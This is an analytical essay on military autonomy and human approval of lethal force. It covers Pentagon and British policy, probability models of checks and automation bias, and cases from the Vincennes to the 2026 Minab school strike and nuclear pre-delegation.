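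Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Among other things, they must verify that the weapon operates only within the time and area its commander intends, that its design accounts for risks to things that are not targets, and that it has undergone realistic testing.

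The main exemption from this senior review for autonomous weapons covers the supervised defence of crewed platforms and bases against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided that the weapons select only equipment, such as missiles, as targets and not people. The exemption therefore applies mostly where there is little time to decide. An army that wants a faster weapon for attack must still go through the review, however large a competitive advantage it expects.

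The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive's requirements for testing and human judgement would still apply, but the senior officials would no longer verify that they had been met. If leaders came to treat rivalry with China or Russia as a permanent urgent need, they could weaken the checks without changing the directive's text. The directive also does not apply to cyber weapons.

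### The revised targeting doctrine and the denials

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which American forces decide what to strike. Bloomberg News journalists read the document, and NDTV carried their report. A new chapter on the future describes a shift from humans who initiate each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." This moves humans from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter also warns that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI may require American forces to adopt "completely autonomous systems." That single-sentence warning contains the first three premises of the competitive argument and its conclusion, without the conditions attached in The Cipher Brief.

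Elsewhere the doctrine is more cautious. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and the need for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. It warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix says that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tool they use. The revision also added material on avoiding harm to civilians, a few weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation of the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

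When Bloomberg asked for comment, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The Joint Staff said the revision came from a multi-year process that drew on exercises and war games. The official was describing current practice, while the controversial sentence is about the future, so both can be accurate. But the directive does not require a human always to be in the loop, and the official did not explain which decisions count as critical. A Phalanx in automatic mode selects its own targets, so the claim about target selection is true only if the Pentagon is not counting such systems. Outsiders cannot compare the statement with the full doctrine, because the latest public version dates from 2018.

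The presidential memorandum followed in June 2026. It gave the defence secretary, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, but whether the Pentagon has issued the update is unconfirmed.

The memorandum could support either a looser or a stricter directive. It tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," but also to test AI systems rigorously and keep them controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a human on the loop would satisfy. The sentence ordering the directive's update calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, but does not mention human judgement over the use of force. Under that wording, a commander could authorise a machine in advance to choose its own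 targets, since the authority would still come down the chain of command.

Bloomberg reports that Anthropic, an American AI company whose models run on the Pentagon's classified networks, fell out with the department after insisting that the technology was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. A supplier with such doubts could still refuse to sell, but it could not use a technical switch to stop a system already in service.

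### Faster approvals and a new command

American leaders have also been shortening the checks before a weapon enters service. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes the counter-drone memo that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed on 28 September 2026. Under the memo, legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need. The military services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless something important has changed. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Anyone who rejects a request must send a signed explanation to the task force that coordinates defence against drones.

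Some of this is sensible, since a second review of an unchanged system takes time and finds little. Counting delay as a risk is also fair, because troops without a defence may die while they wait for one. The rule on rejections is more doubtful, because it makes it harder for officials to refuse, which is sometimes their job. The memo does not change the rules on how troops may use the weapons.

Checks such as testing and monitoring can also weaken when there are too few staff to carry them out. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and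 three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after its release. The division that teaches staff about the guidelines was allowed to hire 10 people, but only three of those posts were filled in February. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the guidelines are not binding.

At the end of September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. The planning effort is called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English archers beat a larger French army. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, points out that France later won the war. A memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a candidate for commander and 1 October 2027 for the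 command's first operational capability.

The command does not exist yet. Vincent reports that it needs authorisation from Congress, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president could create it alone. It adds that the Senate would have to confirm the commander and that the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with narrower purchasing powers. By December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support in Congress as uncertain.

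Despite its name, the command would deal with all unmanned systems, including drones that people steer. Its approved mission is to build these systems quickly and cheaply, and does not include removing human approval. But it could still change the balance of interests inside the Pentagon. Horowitz and colleagues expected cautious bureaucracies to slow the adoption of risky automation, and a command whose success depends on fielding autonomous systems would have less reason to be cautious.

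### British policy

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy paper from Britain's Ministry of Defence, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean real-time supervision or limits that people set on a system before it operates. Like the American directive, the paper does not require a person to approve each target. The ministry still says publicly that it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*.

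The contracts in that article are for Asgard, a British programme to find and strike targets faster and at greater range. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that will develop software for it over four years. The software is for the "decide" step, where people who make the competitive argument see the delay, but the ministry says it is meant to support decisions by military personnel. Critics of the programme, including the campaign group Drone Wars UK, warn that faster targeting will lead to more civilian deaths.

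In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that the ministry was reconsidering whether a human should always choose the target. Semafor quotes an official in the article as saying that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." Vesti.ru, a Russian news site that summarised the same article, attributes the remark to Al Carns, the armed forces minister. By its account, Carns said that people ought to be involved but that it must always be possible to remove them in exceptional circumstances.

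David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, has moved in the same direction. In 2014 he chaired a commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could reliably tell civilians from combatants. According to Vesti.bg, which relayed an interview in The Guardian, he changed his mind because of the growing speed of war and the arrival of generative AI. He now expects people to be on the loop, supervising machines that work within moral rules that humans designed. Of his two reasons, the speed of war affects a, the gain from removing individual approvals, but not c, which depends on how reliable the AI is.

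Carns asked only for the ability to act without human approval, not for a decision to use it. But troops cannot safely improvise that ability in an emergency. In peacetime, engineers would have to build and test a mode that needs no human approval, and soldiers would have to train with it. That is hard to reconcile with the ministry's assurance about fully autonomous weapons, unless a weapon that chooses its own targets within preset limits does not count as fully autonomous. The 2022 paper can be read that way.

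## What shortened checks do to errors and to human judgement

The case for dropping a check to keep up with a rival depends on how much harm the resulting accidents would do. Simple probability shows that this harm can grow quickly, and how quickly depends largely on how rare real attacks are.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a warning system examines a million radar contacts, of which 100 are real attacks and 999,900 are harmless. The defenders first check a contact's speed and course, then request identification by radio signal, and finally compare the contact with flight plans. Each of these three checks flags 99 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless contacts. Assume the checks are independent, so a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in another more likely.

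| Checks passed as a threat | Attacks still flagged | Harmless contacts still flagged | Chance that a flagged contact is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and course | 99 | 9,999 | About 1% |
| Plus radio identification | 98 | 100 | About 50% |
| Plus flight plans | 97 | 1 | About 99% |

If a crew relies on a single check that is 99 percent accurate, about 99 of every 100 contacts it shoots at will be harmless, because harmless contacts far outnumber attacks.

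The same result follows from odds. Before any check, the odds of an attack are 1 to 9,999. A positive result is 0.99/0.01 = 99 times as likely from an attack as from a harmless contact, so each one multiplies the odds by 99:

- one check: 99/9,999 ≈ 0.0099, a probability of about 1 percent
- two checks: 99²/9,999 ≈ 0.98, about 50 percent
- three checks: 99³/9,999 ≈ 97, about 99 percent

If the defenders stop comparing contacts with flight plans, they catch one more attack per million contacts and shoot at 99 more harmless ones. Judged by errors alone, dropping the comparison is worthwhile only if a missed attack is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. But if the comparison takes so long that every response comes too late, keeping it means missing every attack. Dropping it then gains 98 timely responses for 99 additional false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed attack is even slightly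 worse than a false alarm. So whether a check fits in the decision window can matter far more than its accuracy.

The base rate also changes with circumstances. If 1 contact in 10 is an attack, a single positive check gives about a 92 percent probability of attack. A ship under heavy attack can therefore reasonably act on less evidence than a ship in quiet waters. The danger is that a crew keeps the settings for a heavy attack when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

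These figures assume that the three checks make errors independently. Suppose instead that a fault, such as a wrong entry in a shared database, causes the other two checks to flag one in ten of the harmless contacts that the speed check flags. All three checks then flag about 1,000 harmless contacts along with 97 attacks, and the probability that a contact flagged by all three is an attack falls from 99 percent to about 9 percent.

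In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recounts leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. The three reports may not have been independent, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seemed. Men who have just heard that the enemy is near, and who are looking at the same ridge, can easily make the same mistake.

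### How much accuracy a second buys

Defenders often gather evidence gradually, one radar sweep after another, and have to decide when they have enough. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a rule for this, the sequential probability ratio test. After each observation, the observer calculates how much more likely that observation would be if the object were an attack than if it were harmless, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. The observer shoots if the total reaches an upper limit, dismisses the object if it falls to a lower limit, and otherwise keeps watching.

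The limits depend on the error rate the observer will accept. Let e be the share of harmless objects that the observer shoots at, and also the share of attacks that the observer dismisses. The upper limit is then ln((1 − e)/e), and the lower limit is the same number with a minus sign. If each sweep moves the total by D on average toward the correct limit, the expected number of sweeps is roughly

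N ≈ (1 − 2e) × ln((1 − e)/e) / D

Evidence measured with natural logarithms is counted in nats, and half a nat typically multiplies the odds by about 1.65. At one sweep per second and 0.5 nats per sweep, reaching an error rate of 1 percent takes about 9 seconds, and reaching 0.01 percent takes about 18.

A crew that cuts its observation time from 18 seconds to 9 therefore makes about a hundred times as many errors, because the time needed grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy. The proportional increase is smaller for a crew that was less accurate to begin with, since going from 9 seconds to 4.5 raises the error rate from 1 percent to about 7.

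These error rates don't account for how rare attacks are. If 1 contact in 10,000 is an attack, the observer needs about 9.2 nats to reach even odds and another 4.6 to reach 99 percent. The three checks in the earlier example supplied this total of 13.8 nats, which takes about 28 one-second sweeps to collect. In the missile defence example, the slow missile left about 64 seconds for judgement and the fast one about 12, so only the slow one left enough time. If 1 contact in 10 is an attack, reaching 99 percent takes only about 14 seconds. This is one reason for a captain to find out beforehand which airliners will pass, since removing known flights from the list raises the share of attacks among the remaining contacts.

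Wald's formula holds only if every sweep adds new information. An airliner with a broken transponder, the device that answers identification requests, will fail to answer the tenth request for the same reason as the first, so the later silences add almost no information. The crew also needs to know how attackers and harmless aircraft usually behave, and the adversary must not be faking signals. Where these assumptions fail, waiting helps less than the formula predicts, and the crew may be much less accurate than it thinks.

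### Automation bias and loss of situational awareness

The formula also assumes that the observer weighs each piece of evidence correctly. People often don't, especially when a machine has already given them an answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it against other evidence. It can lead someone to miss a problem the machine did not report, or to follow its bad advice.

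Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students in a simulated flight task watched gauges, which were always right, and responded to events. Half had only the gauges, while the others also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid was very reliable but not perfect.

On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97 percent of these events, compared with 59 percent for students who had it. On six other occasions the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though they had all the information they needed to reject it.

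That 65 percent makes a person's approval weak evidence of an attack. Suppose a machine flags a contact, which brings the probability of an attack to 1 percent, and a person then reviews it. If the person approves 99 percent of real attacks but also 65 percent of the machine's false alarms, approval multiplies the odds by only 0.99/0.65, or about 1.5. The probability rises from 1 percent to about 1.5 percent, whereas an independent check with 99 percent accuracy would have raised it to 50 percent.

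The students' error rate won't carry over directly to a missile crew. But training alone does not seem to solve the problem, since Mosier and colleagues had found the same two kinds of error among professional airline pilots in a simulator.

A related problem is loss of situational awareness, which means no longer knowing what is nearby, what it is doing and what it will probably do next. An operator who only watches a system can lose track of these things more easily than one who controls it directly. If the operator needs 15 seconds to understand why the system is about to fire, a 12-second window to veto the shot is too short for a real check.

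### USS Vincennes, 1988

The US Navy's investigation into the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 found that the ship's computer had the right data and the crew misread it, although people sometimes cite the case as a failure of automation.

The cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The ship's Aegis combat system did not choose the target. Captain Will Rogers had to authorise the shot, so a human was in the loop. By the navy's reckoning, he decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he learned of the aircraft as a possible threat. Two missiles hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

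The crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving toward the ship. One operator had picked up a military identification code, probably from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because his equipment was still querying the area around the airport. He also looked in a timetable for the flight, which had left about 27 minutes late, and did not find it. Crew members then called out that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed.

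The Aegis recordings showed an aircraft climbing through about 12,000 feet at a normal speed for an airliner and transmitting a civilian code. The ship's large displays did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from a small screen and compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The ship sent radio warnings, but most were on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. The pilots may not have realised that the others were meant for them.

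Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably caused crew members to distort the data without realising it. He also thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. The navy was investigating itself, which is a reason for caution, but the recordings are strong evidence because they contradict the navy's own crew.

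Lack of time was only part of the problem. Three minutes and 40 seconds is 12 times as long as the 18 seconds in the example above, and the altitude readings kept coming. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was following the same aircraft and judged it not to be a threat. But Rogers was also directing a gun battle, so he could give the aircraft only part of his attention.

He also had good reason to fear missing an attack. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the Stark had not fired back. A captain who remembers that will shoot on weaker evidence. Still, the larger mistake on the Vincennes was in estimating p, the probability of an attack. If the crew had read the altitude correctly, even a captain with a low threshold would have had much less reason to fire.

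### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot crews made the opposite mistake and trusted a machine that was wrong.

On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado as it returned to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The software's criteria for such missiles were broad, and the Tornado's path met them. The aircraft's identification equipment was apparently not working. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and believed that a missile was coming at them.

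The British Ministry of Defence found that the army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training had concentrated on recognising threats and had not prepared them well for false alarms. Their battery also lacked full communications with headquarters, where others might have recognised the aircraft. If they had waited for a few more sweeps, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it, but waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

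On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had displayed what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. According to Scharre's reconstruction, the crew had the Patriot in automatic firing mode but kept the launchers on standby, which prevented it from firing. An officer then ordered the launchers to be ready, meaning only to prepare for a shot. Because automatic mode was on, the computer fired once the launchers were ready. The crew had expected to make another decision before firing, but the order to ready the launchers was the last human decision the system required.

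The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reviewed the Patriot's performance and noted that crews had been operating a largely automatic system designed for heavy missile attacks. But in about 30 days of major combat, there were nine engagements with Iraqi ballistic missiles and 41,000 sorties by coalition aircraft, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. At that ratio, when a check that is 99 percent accurate identifies a missile, it is right only about 2 percent of the time. Sorties are a rough measure of what a given battery saw on its radar, but friendly flights clearly far outnumbered missiles. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

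### Approvals in about 20 seconds in Gaza

An incoming missile limits how long a crew can think. When software produces thousands of targets for attack, the time to review each one depends on how many targets there are and how many people are available to review them.

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The sources also said the military knew from a sample that about 10 percent of the identifications were wrong.

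The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently to verify that an attack would be lawful.

This reply contradicts the officers about what Lavender was, but it does not show how long the reviews took. People can spend only 20 seconds on a review even when a rule requires an independent examination. Records of approval times would help, but the military has not published any.

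If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked, and confirming that a target is a man would catch few of those errors. Reviewing all 37,000 would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 18,500 hours at half an hour each. According to Abraham's sources, the military often attacked these people at home, so there was usually no incoming weapon that forced a decision within seconds. A longer review would have required more analysts or fewer strikes.

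### The Minab school strike, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The most detailed account of how this happened is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

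American intelligence had identified the site years earlier as part of a military compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The old classification stayed in that database and passed into Maven, software made by the American company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps staff plan strikes.

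American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials said the demand for such a large opening attack shortened the time for finalising targets. Preparing target lists used to take staff hours, but with Maven much of that work took minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to point out old or inconsistent information, though it is not clear why.

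Another check had almost disappeared before the war. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a Pentagon programme, launched in 2022, that called for mapping where civilians were and analysing the risks before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one, according to the officials in the Los Angeles Times, and nobody from the team reviewed the school site. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not mandatory.

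Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the previous year. They were speaking generally, and it is uncertain whether a review would have caught the mistake in Minab. But the evidence was visible from space, and reviewers look for this kind of mistake.

According to an article in War on the Rocks, a thousand strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. This figure is a little misleading because it assumes that staff review targets one after another on the day of the attack. Several teams can work at once, and they can start earlier. If a review takes half an hour, ten people working ten hours a day need five days for 1,000 targets, while one person needs 50. Cutting the number of reviewers from ten to one therefore affected the time available as much as anything Iran could do.

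Planners had a real reason to strike many targets at once, because they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. That does not explain the hurry to approve this building, since the United States chose the day of the attack, as did the people who sent the drone to Zaporizhzhia. If the records for 1,000 targets were 99 percent correct, ten would still be wrong, so a large opening attack needs more checking beforehand.

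### What remains disputed about Minab

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile. President Trump said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that senior officials intended to delay the investigation's report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was ongoing. Both houses of Congress had draft legislation to force the report's release.

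A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that American forces had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. Its account differs from the Pentagon officials' in one respect, which is that it says the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it. The accounts could both be true, since a report about a commander would seem more plausible at a site listed as a military facility. But the Pentagon officials' account points to a failure to maintain an old record, while the mission's points to a failure to check a new report.

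The role of AI is also disputed. The Pentagon officials partly blame excessive reliance on Maven. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding errors in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Cooper has said that humans kept final authority over what to strike and when.

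The evidence so far suggests that AI did not create the original mistake, because the database already listed the site as a military facility. But Maven helped move the site through planning quickly, and some of its users seem to have checked less because they thought the software was checking. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies. If so, software could have usefully checked the target in Minab too, but nobody had yet built that check into the system.

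Reports of the death toll vary. Shalev cites the Minab prosecutor's count of 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and independent investigators' count of 157, including 123 children. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a Russian state media report that cites Iran's Press TV, gives 168 dead, including 123 children. Mehr News Agency's *Iran’s military chief vows to avenge Minab martyrs blood* gives 175. The two highest totals come from Iranian state media, but all the accounts that count children give nearly the same number.

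### How approval stops working as a check

Witnesses at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI helps make (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The cases above suggest several ways an approval can lose its value while the procedure stays the same.

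The person may have too little time to examine evidence that could change the decision. Twenty seconds is enough to read a name and confirm that a target is a man, but hardly enough to question the evidence that he is a militant. Even with enough time, a person may see only what the machine has selected. War on the Rocks calls this a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees. A commander who receives ten recommended targets can reject some, but may never learn which options or contrary evidence the software left out.

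Long chains of approval have a different weakness. American targeting traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, but their approvals are not independent if they all work from the same wrong record. In the odds calculation, a signature from someone who has only read the previous person's conclusion multiplies the odds by about one, so five such signatures barely change them. Each person may also check less carefully because others are checking too.

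Refusing can also be harder than approving. A reviewer who stops a strike delays an operation, usually has to explain why, and may turn out to be wrong, while one who approves is doing what everyone expects. Time pressure makes refusing even harder, because questioning the machine's reasoning uses up the time the machine was supposed to save.

A record of who approved what shows none of this. A low refusal rate doesn't prove much either, since the machine could be nearly always right or the reviewers could have stopped looking. One way to tell is to include some targets known to be wrong in an exercise, without telling reviewers which they are. If reviewers approve 18 out of 20 planted errors, they are catching only a tenth of them, whatever the rules require. An army should run this test before it cuts other safeguards on the grounds that a human still approves every strike.

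## The Dr. Strangelove case: delegated launch and automatic retaliation

In Gaza and Minab, people approved strikes without checking them properly. Nuclear planners have also worried that nobody would be left to approve a strike. An enemy might open a war by killing the other side's leaders or cutting their communications, which strategists call decapitation. A government can prepare for this by authorising officers to retaliate without a fresh order, or by building a machine that retaliates by itself. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the United States has given officers this authority, the Soviet Union has built such a machine, and the two arrangements together destroy the world.

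### Plan R and the radio lock

The film's American war plan, Plan R, allows a fairly junior general to order nuclear retaliation if a surprise attack has destroyed Washington. General Jack Ripper, who commands a bomber base, uses the plan although nobody has attacked. He believes that communists are poisoning Americans through fluoridated water, and he expects the president to launch everything else once the bombers are on their way. The crews, already airborne, doubt the order and ask their own base to confirm it, but Ripper controls the base.

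Under Plan R, the crews also switch on a radio attachment that blocks every message without a secret three-letter prefix. It is meant to keep out fake orders from the enemy, but because only Ripper knows the prefix, it also blocks the president's recall. Three letters allow 26³ = 17,576 combinations, and a general tells the president that transmitting them all would take two and a half days, or about 12 seconds each. The bombers will be inside Soviet radar cover in 18 minutes, which is enough time to try about 88 combinations and gives the staff a 0.5 percent chance of finding the right one.

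A British officer finally guesses the prefix from Ripper's doodles. The surviving bombers turn back, except for one whose radio a Soviet missile has wrecked.

This arrangement turns one officer's statement that an attack has happened into an order to the bombers. Nobody checks the statement, because the plan is meant for when everyone who could check it is dead. The radio lock works, but it only tests whether the sender knows the prefix, not whether Washington still exists or whether Ripper is sane. A sealed copy of the prefix in Washington would have let the president recall every bomber before the Soviet defences fired at any of them, but it would also have given spies one more place to steal the prefix from.

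### The machine that nobody could switch off

While the president tries to recall the bombers, the Soviet ambassador reveals that his country has built a doomsday machine. Its computers will set off buried bombs if they detect a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union or if anyone tries to disconnect the machine. The fallout would make the Earth's surface uninhabitable for 93 years.

The machine fails because its computers register a nuclear explosion but not that it came from a single American bomber, which the US government had helped the Soviets try to shoot down. The Soviet premier knows this because the American president has told him by telephone, but he cannot use the knowledge to stop the machine.

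He had also kept the machine secret, intending to announce it the following Monday. Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, points out that keeping it secret defeats its purpose. If the Americans had known about the machine, they would have had a strong reason to take Plan R away from officers like Ripper.

### Kahn, Schelling and the value of certainty

Kubrick took the idea from Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn imagined a computer that would destroy all human life if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. He wrote that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, hard to set off by accident, and controllable. A doomsday machine met many of these criteria, but Kahn rejected it because it was not controllable and a single failure would kill everyone.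 He wanted to show readers where an exclusive concern with deterrence would lead.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained the logic of commitment in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). After a first strike has destroyed their country, surviving leaders might decide against retaliating, because it would not bring anyone back and might provoke further attacks. An attacker who foresees this may risk a strike. If the leaders have given up the power to decide, the attacker can no longer hope that they will hold back. An army that burns the bridge behind it gains in the same way, because the enemy can see that it will not retreat. In both cases the other side has to know about the commitment while it can still change course.

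The condition for deterrence is easy to write down. Let G be what an attacker expects to gain, L what retaliation would cost, and q the attacker's estimate of the probability that retaliation will follow. The attacker is better off not attacking when

q × L > G, or q > G/L.

An automatic machine pushes q toward 1 only if the attacker believes in it. Keeping the machine secret leaves q unchanged without reducing the risk of an accident.

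By the same formula, retaliation often doesn't have to be certain to deter an attack. If retaliation would harm an attacker a hundred times as much as the attack could benefit it, any q above 1 percent is enough. A country whose enemies already think it will probably retaliate gains little from the machine. Schelling also wrote about threats that leave something to chance, in which a country deters by creating some risk of disaster instead of promising disaster.

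One has to weigh the gain in q against the chance that the machine fires by mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly risk of a deliberate attack is 0.2 percent without the machine and 0.1 percent with it, and that the machine has a 0.5 percent chance of misfiring each year. The machine then raises the total risk from 0.2 to 0.6 percent a year, or from about 10 to about 26 percent over 50 years. It would have to misfire less than once in a thousand years to lower the risk of war at all, and the wars it started would be worse.

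*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a survey on whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. More than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. Some read that an automatic system would carry out the threat, and others read that people would. Automation made the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would launch. The parliamentarians did not find the automated threat more believable on average, but it made them nine points more willing to back down.

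The result for the public is fairly strong, but the result for the parliamentarians is weak because, if about 50 of them read each version, a simple comparison could show a nine-point gap by chance. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects modest. They also point out that outsiders could hardly verify such a system, so a government might bluff about having one. A successful bluff would raise q without risking a misfire, which is one reason for rivals to doubt the announcement.

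### American pre-delegation

When *Dr. Strangelove* opened in January 1964, senior American officers already had some of the authority it depicted. President Eisenhower had approved instructions in late 1959 that let top commanders use nuclear weapons in an emergency without asking him, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). This practice is called pre-delegation. Eisenhower had much the same worry about it as Kubrick, that an officer might misuse the authority.

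*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how Eisenhower authorized some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. They included the heads of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and of the European and Atlantic commands. The authority applied to major attacks when there was no time or no way to reach the president, and it lapsed as soon as anyone could reach him or his successor. Eisenhower tightened the wording over many months so that nobody would assume the authority through accident or misinformation. He said that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out," and he wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions.

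A commander's authority depended on the target. In September 1964 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, summarised the rules in a memorandum to President Johnson, which the National Security Archive later published.

| Situation | What a commander could do without the president's decision |
|---|---|
| Bombers approaching, or submarines about to fire at the United States | Use nuclear weapons against them in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, without consulting anyone |
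| Soviet attack on American forces abroad | Try to reach the president; failing that, strike the attacking forces, but not automatically Soviet territory |
| Soviet strategic attack on the United States | Try to reach the president; failing that, the head of the Strategic Air Command could attack Soviet territory |

The permission was therefore widest where there was the least time to decide and a mistake would do the least harm. Feaver and Geers also think the case for pre-delegation is much stronger for defensive weapons. A nuclear air-defence missile is useful only for a very short time, and it would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada. A bomb on Soviet territory would have created much more pressure to escalate.

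The real instructions named officers of much higher rank than Plan R did, and usually required an attempt to reach the president. But they had the same weakness as Plan R, because the officer on the spot judged whether the conditions had been met. Burr notes that they also did not generally distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces abroad, so the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war if conventional forces were overwhelming his troops.

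Some officers wanted more freedom than this. In 1957, General Curtis LeMay, who led the Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that he would destroy Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. Feaver and Geers write that LeMay believed he had gained the authority to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington. Destroying bombers before they took off would have gone well beyond that authority.

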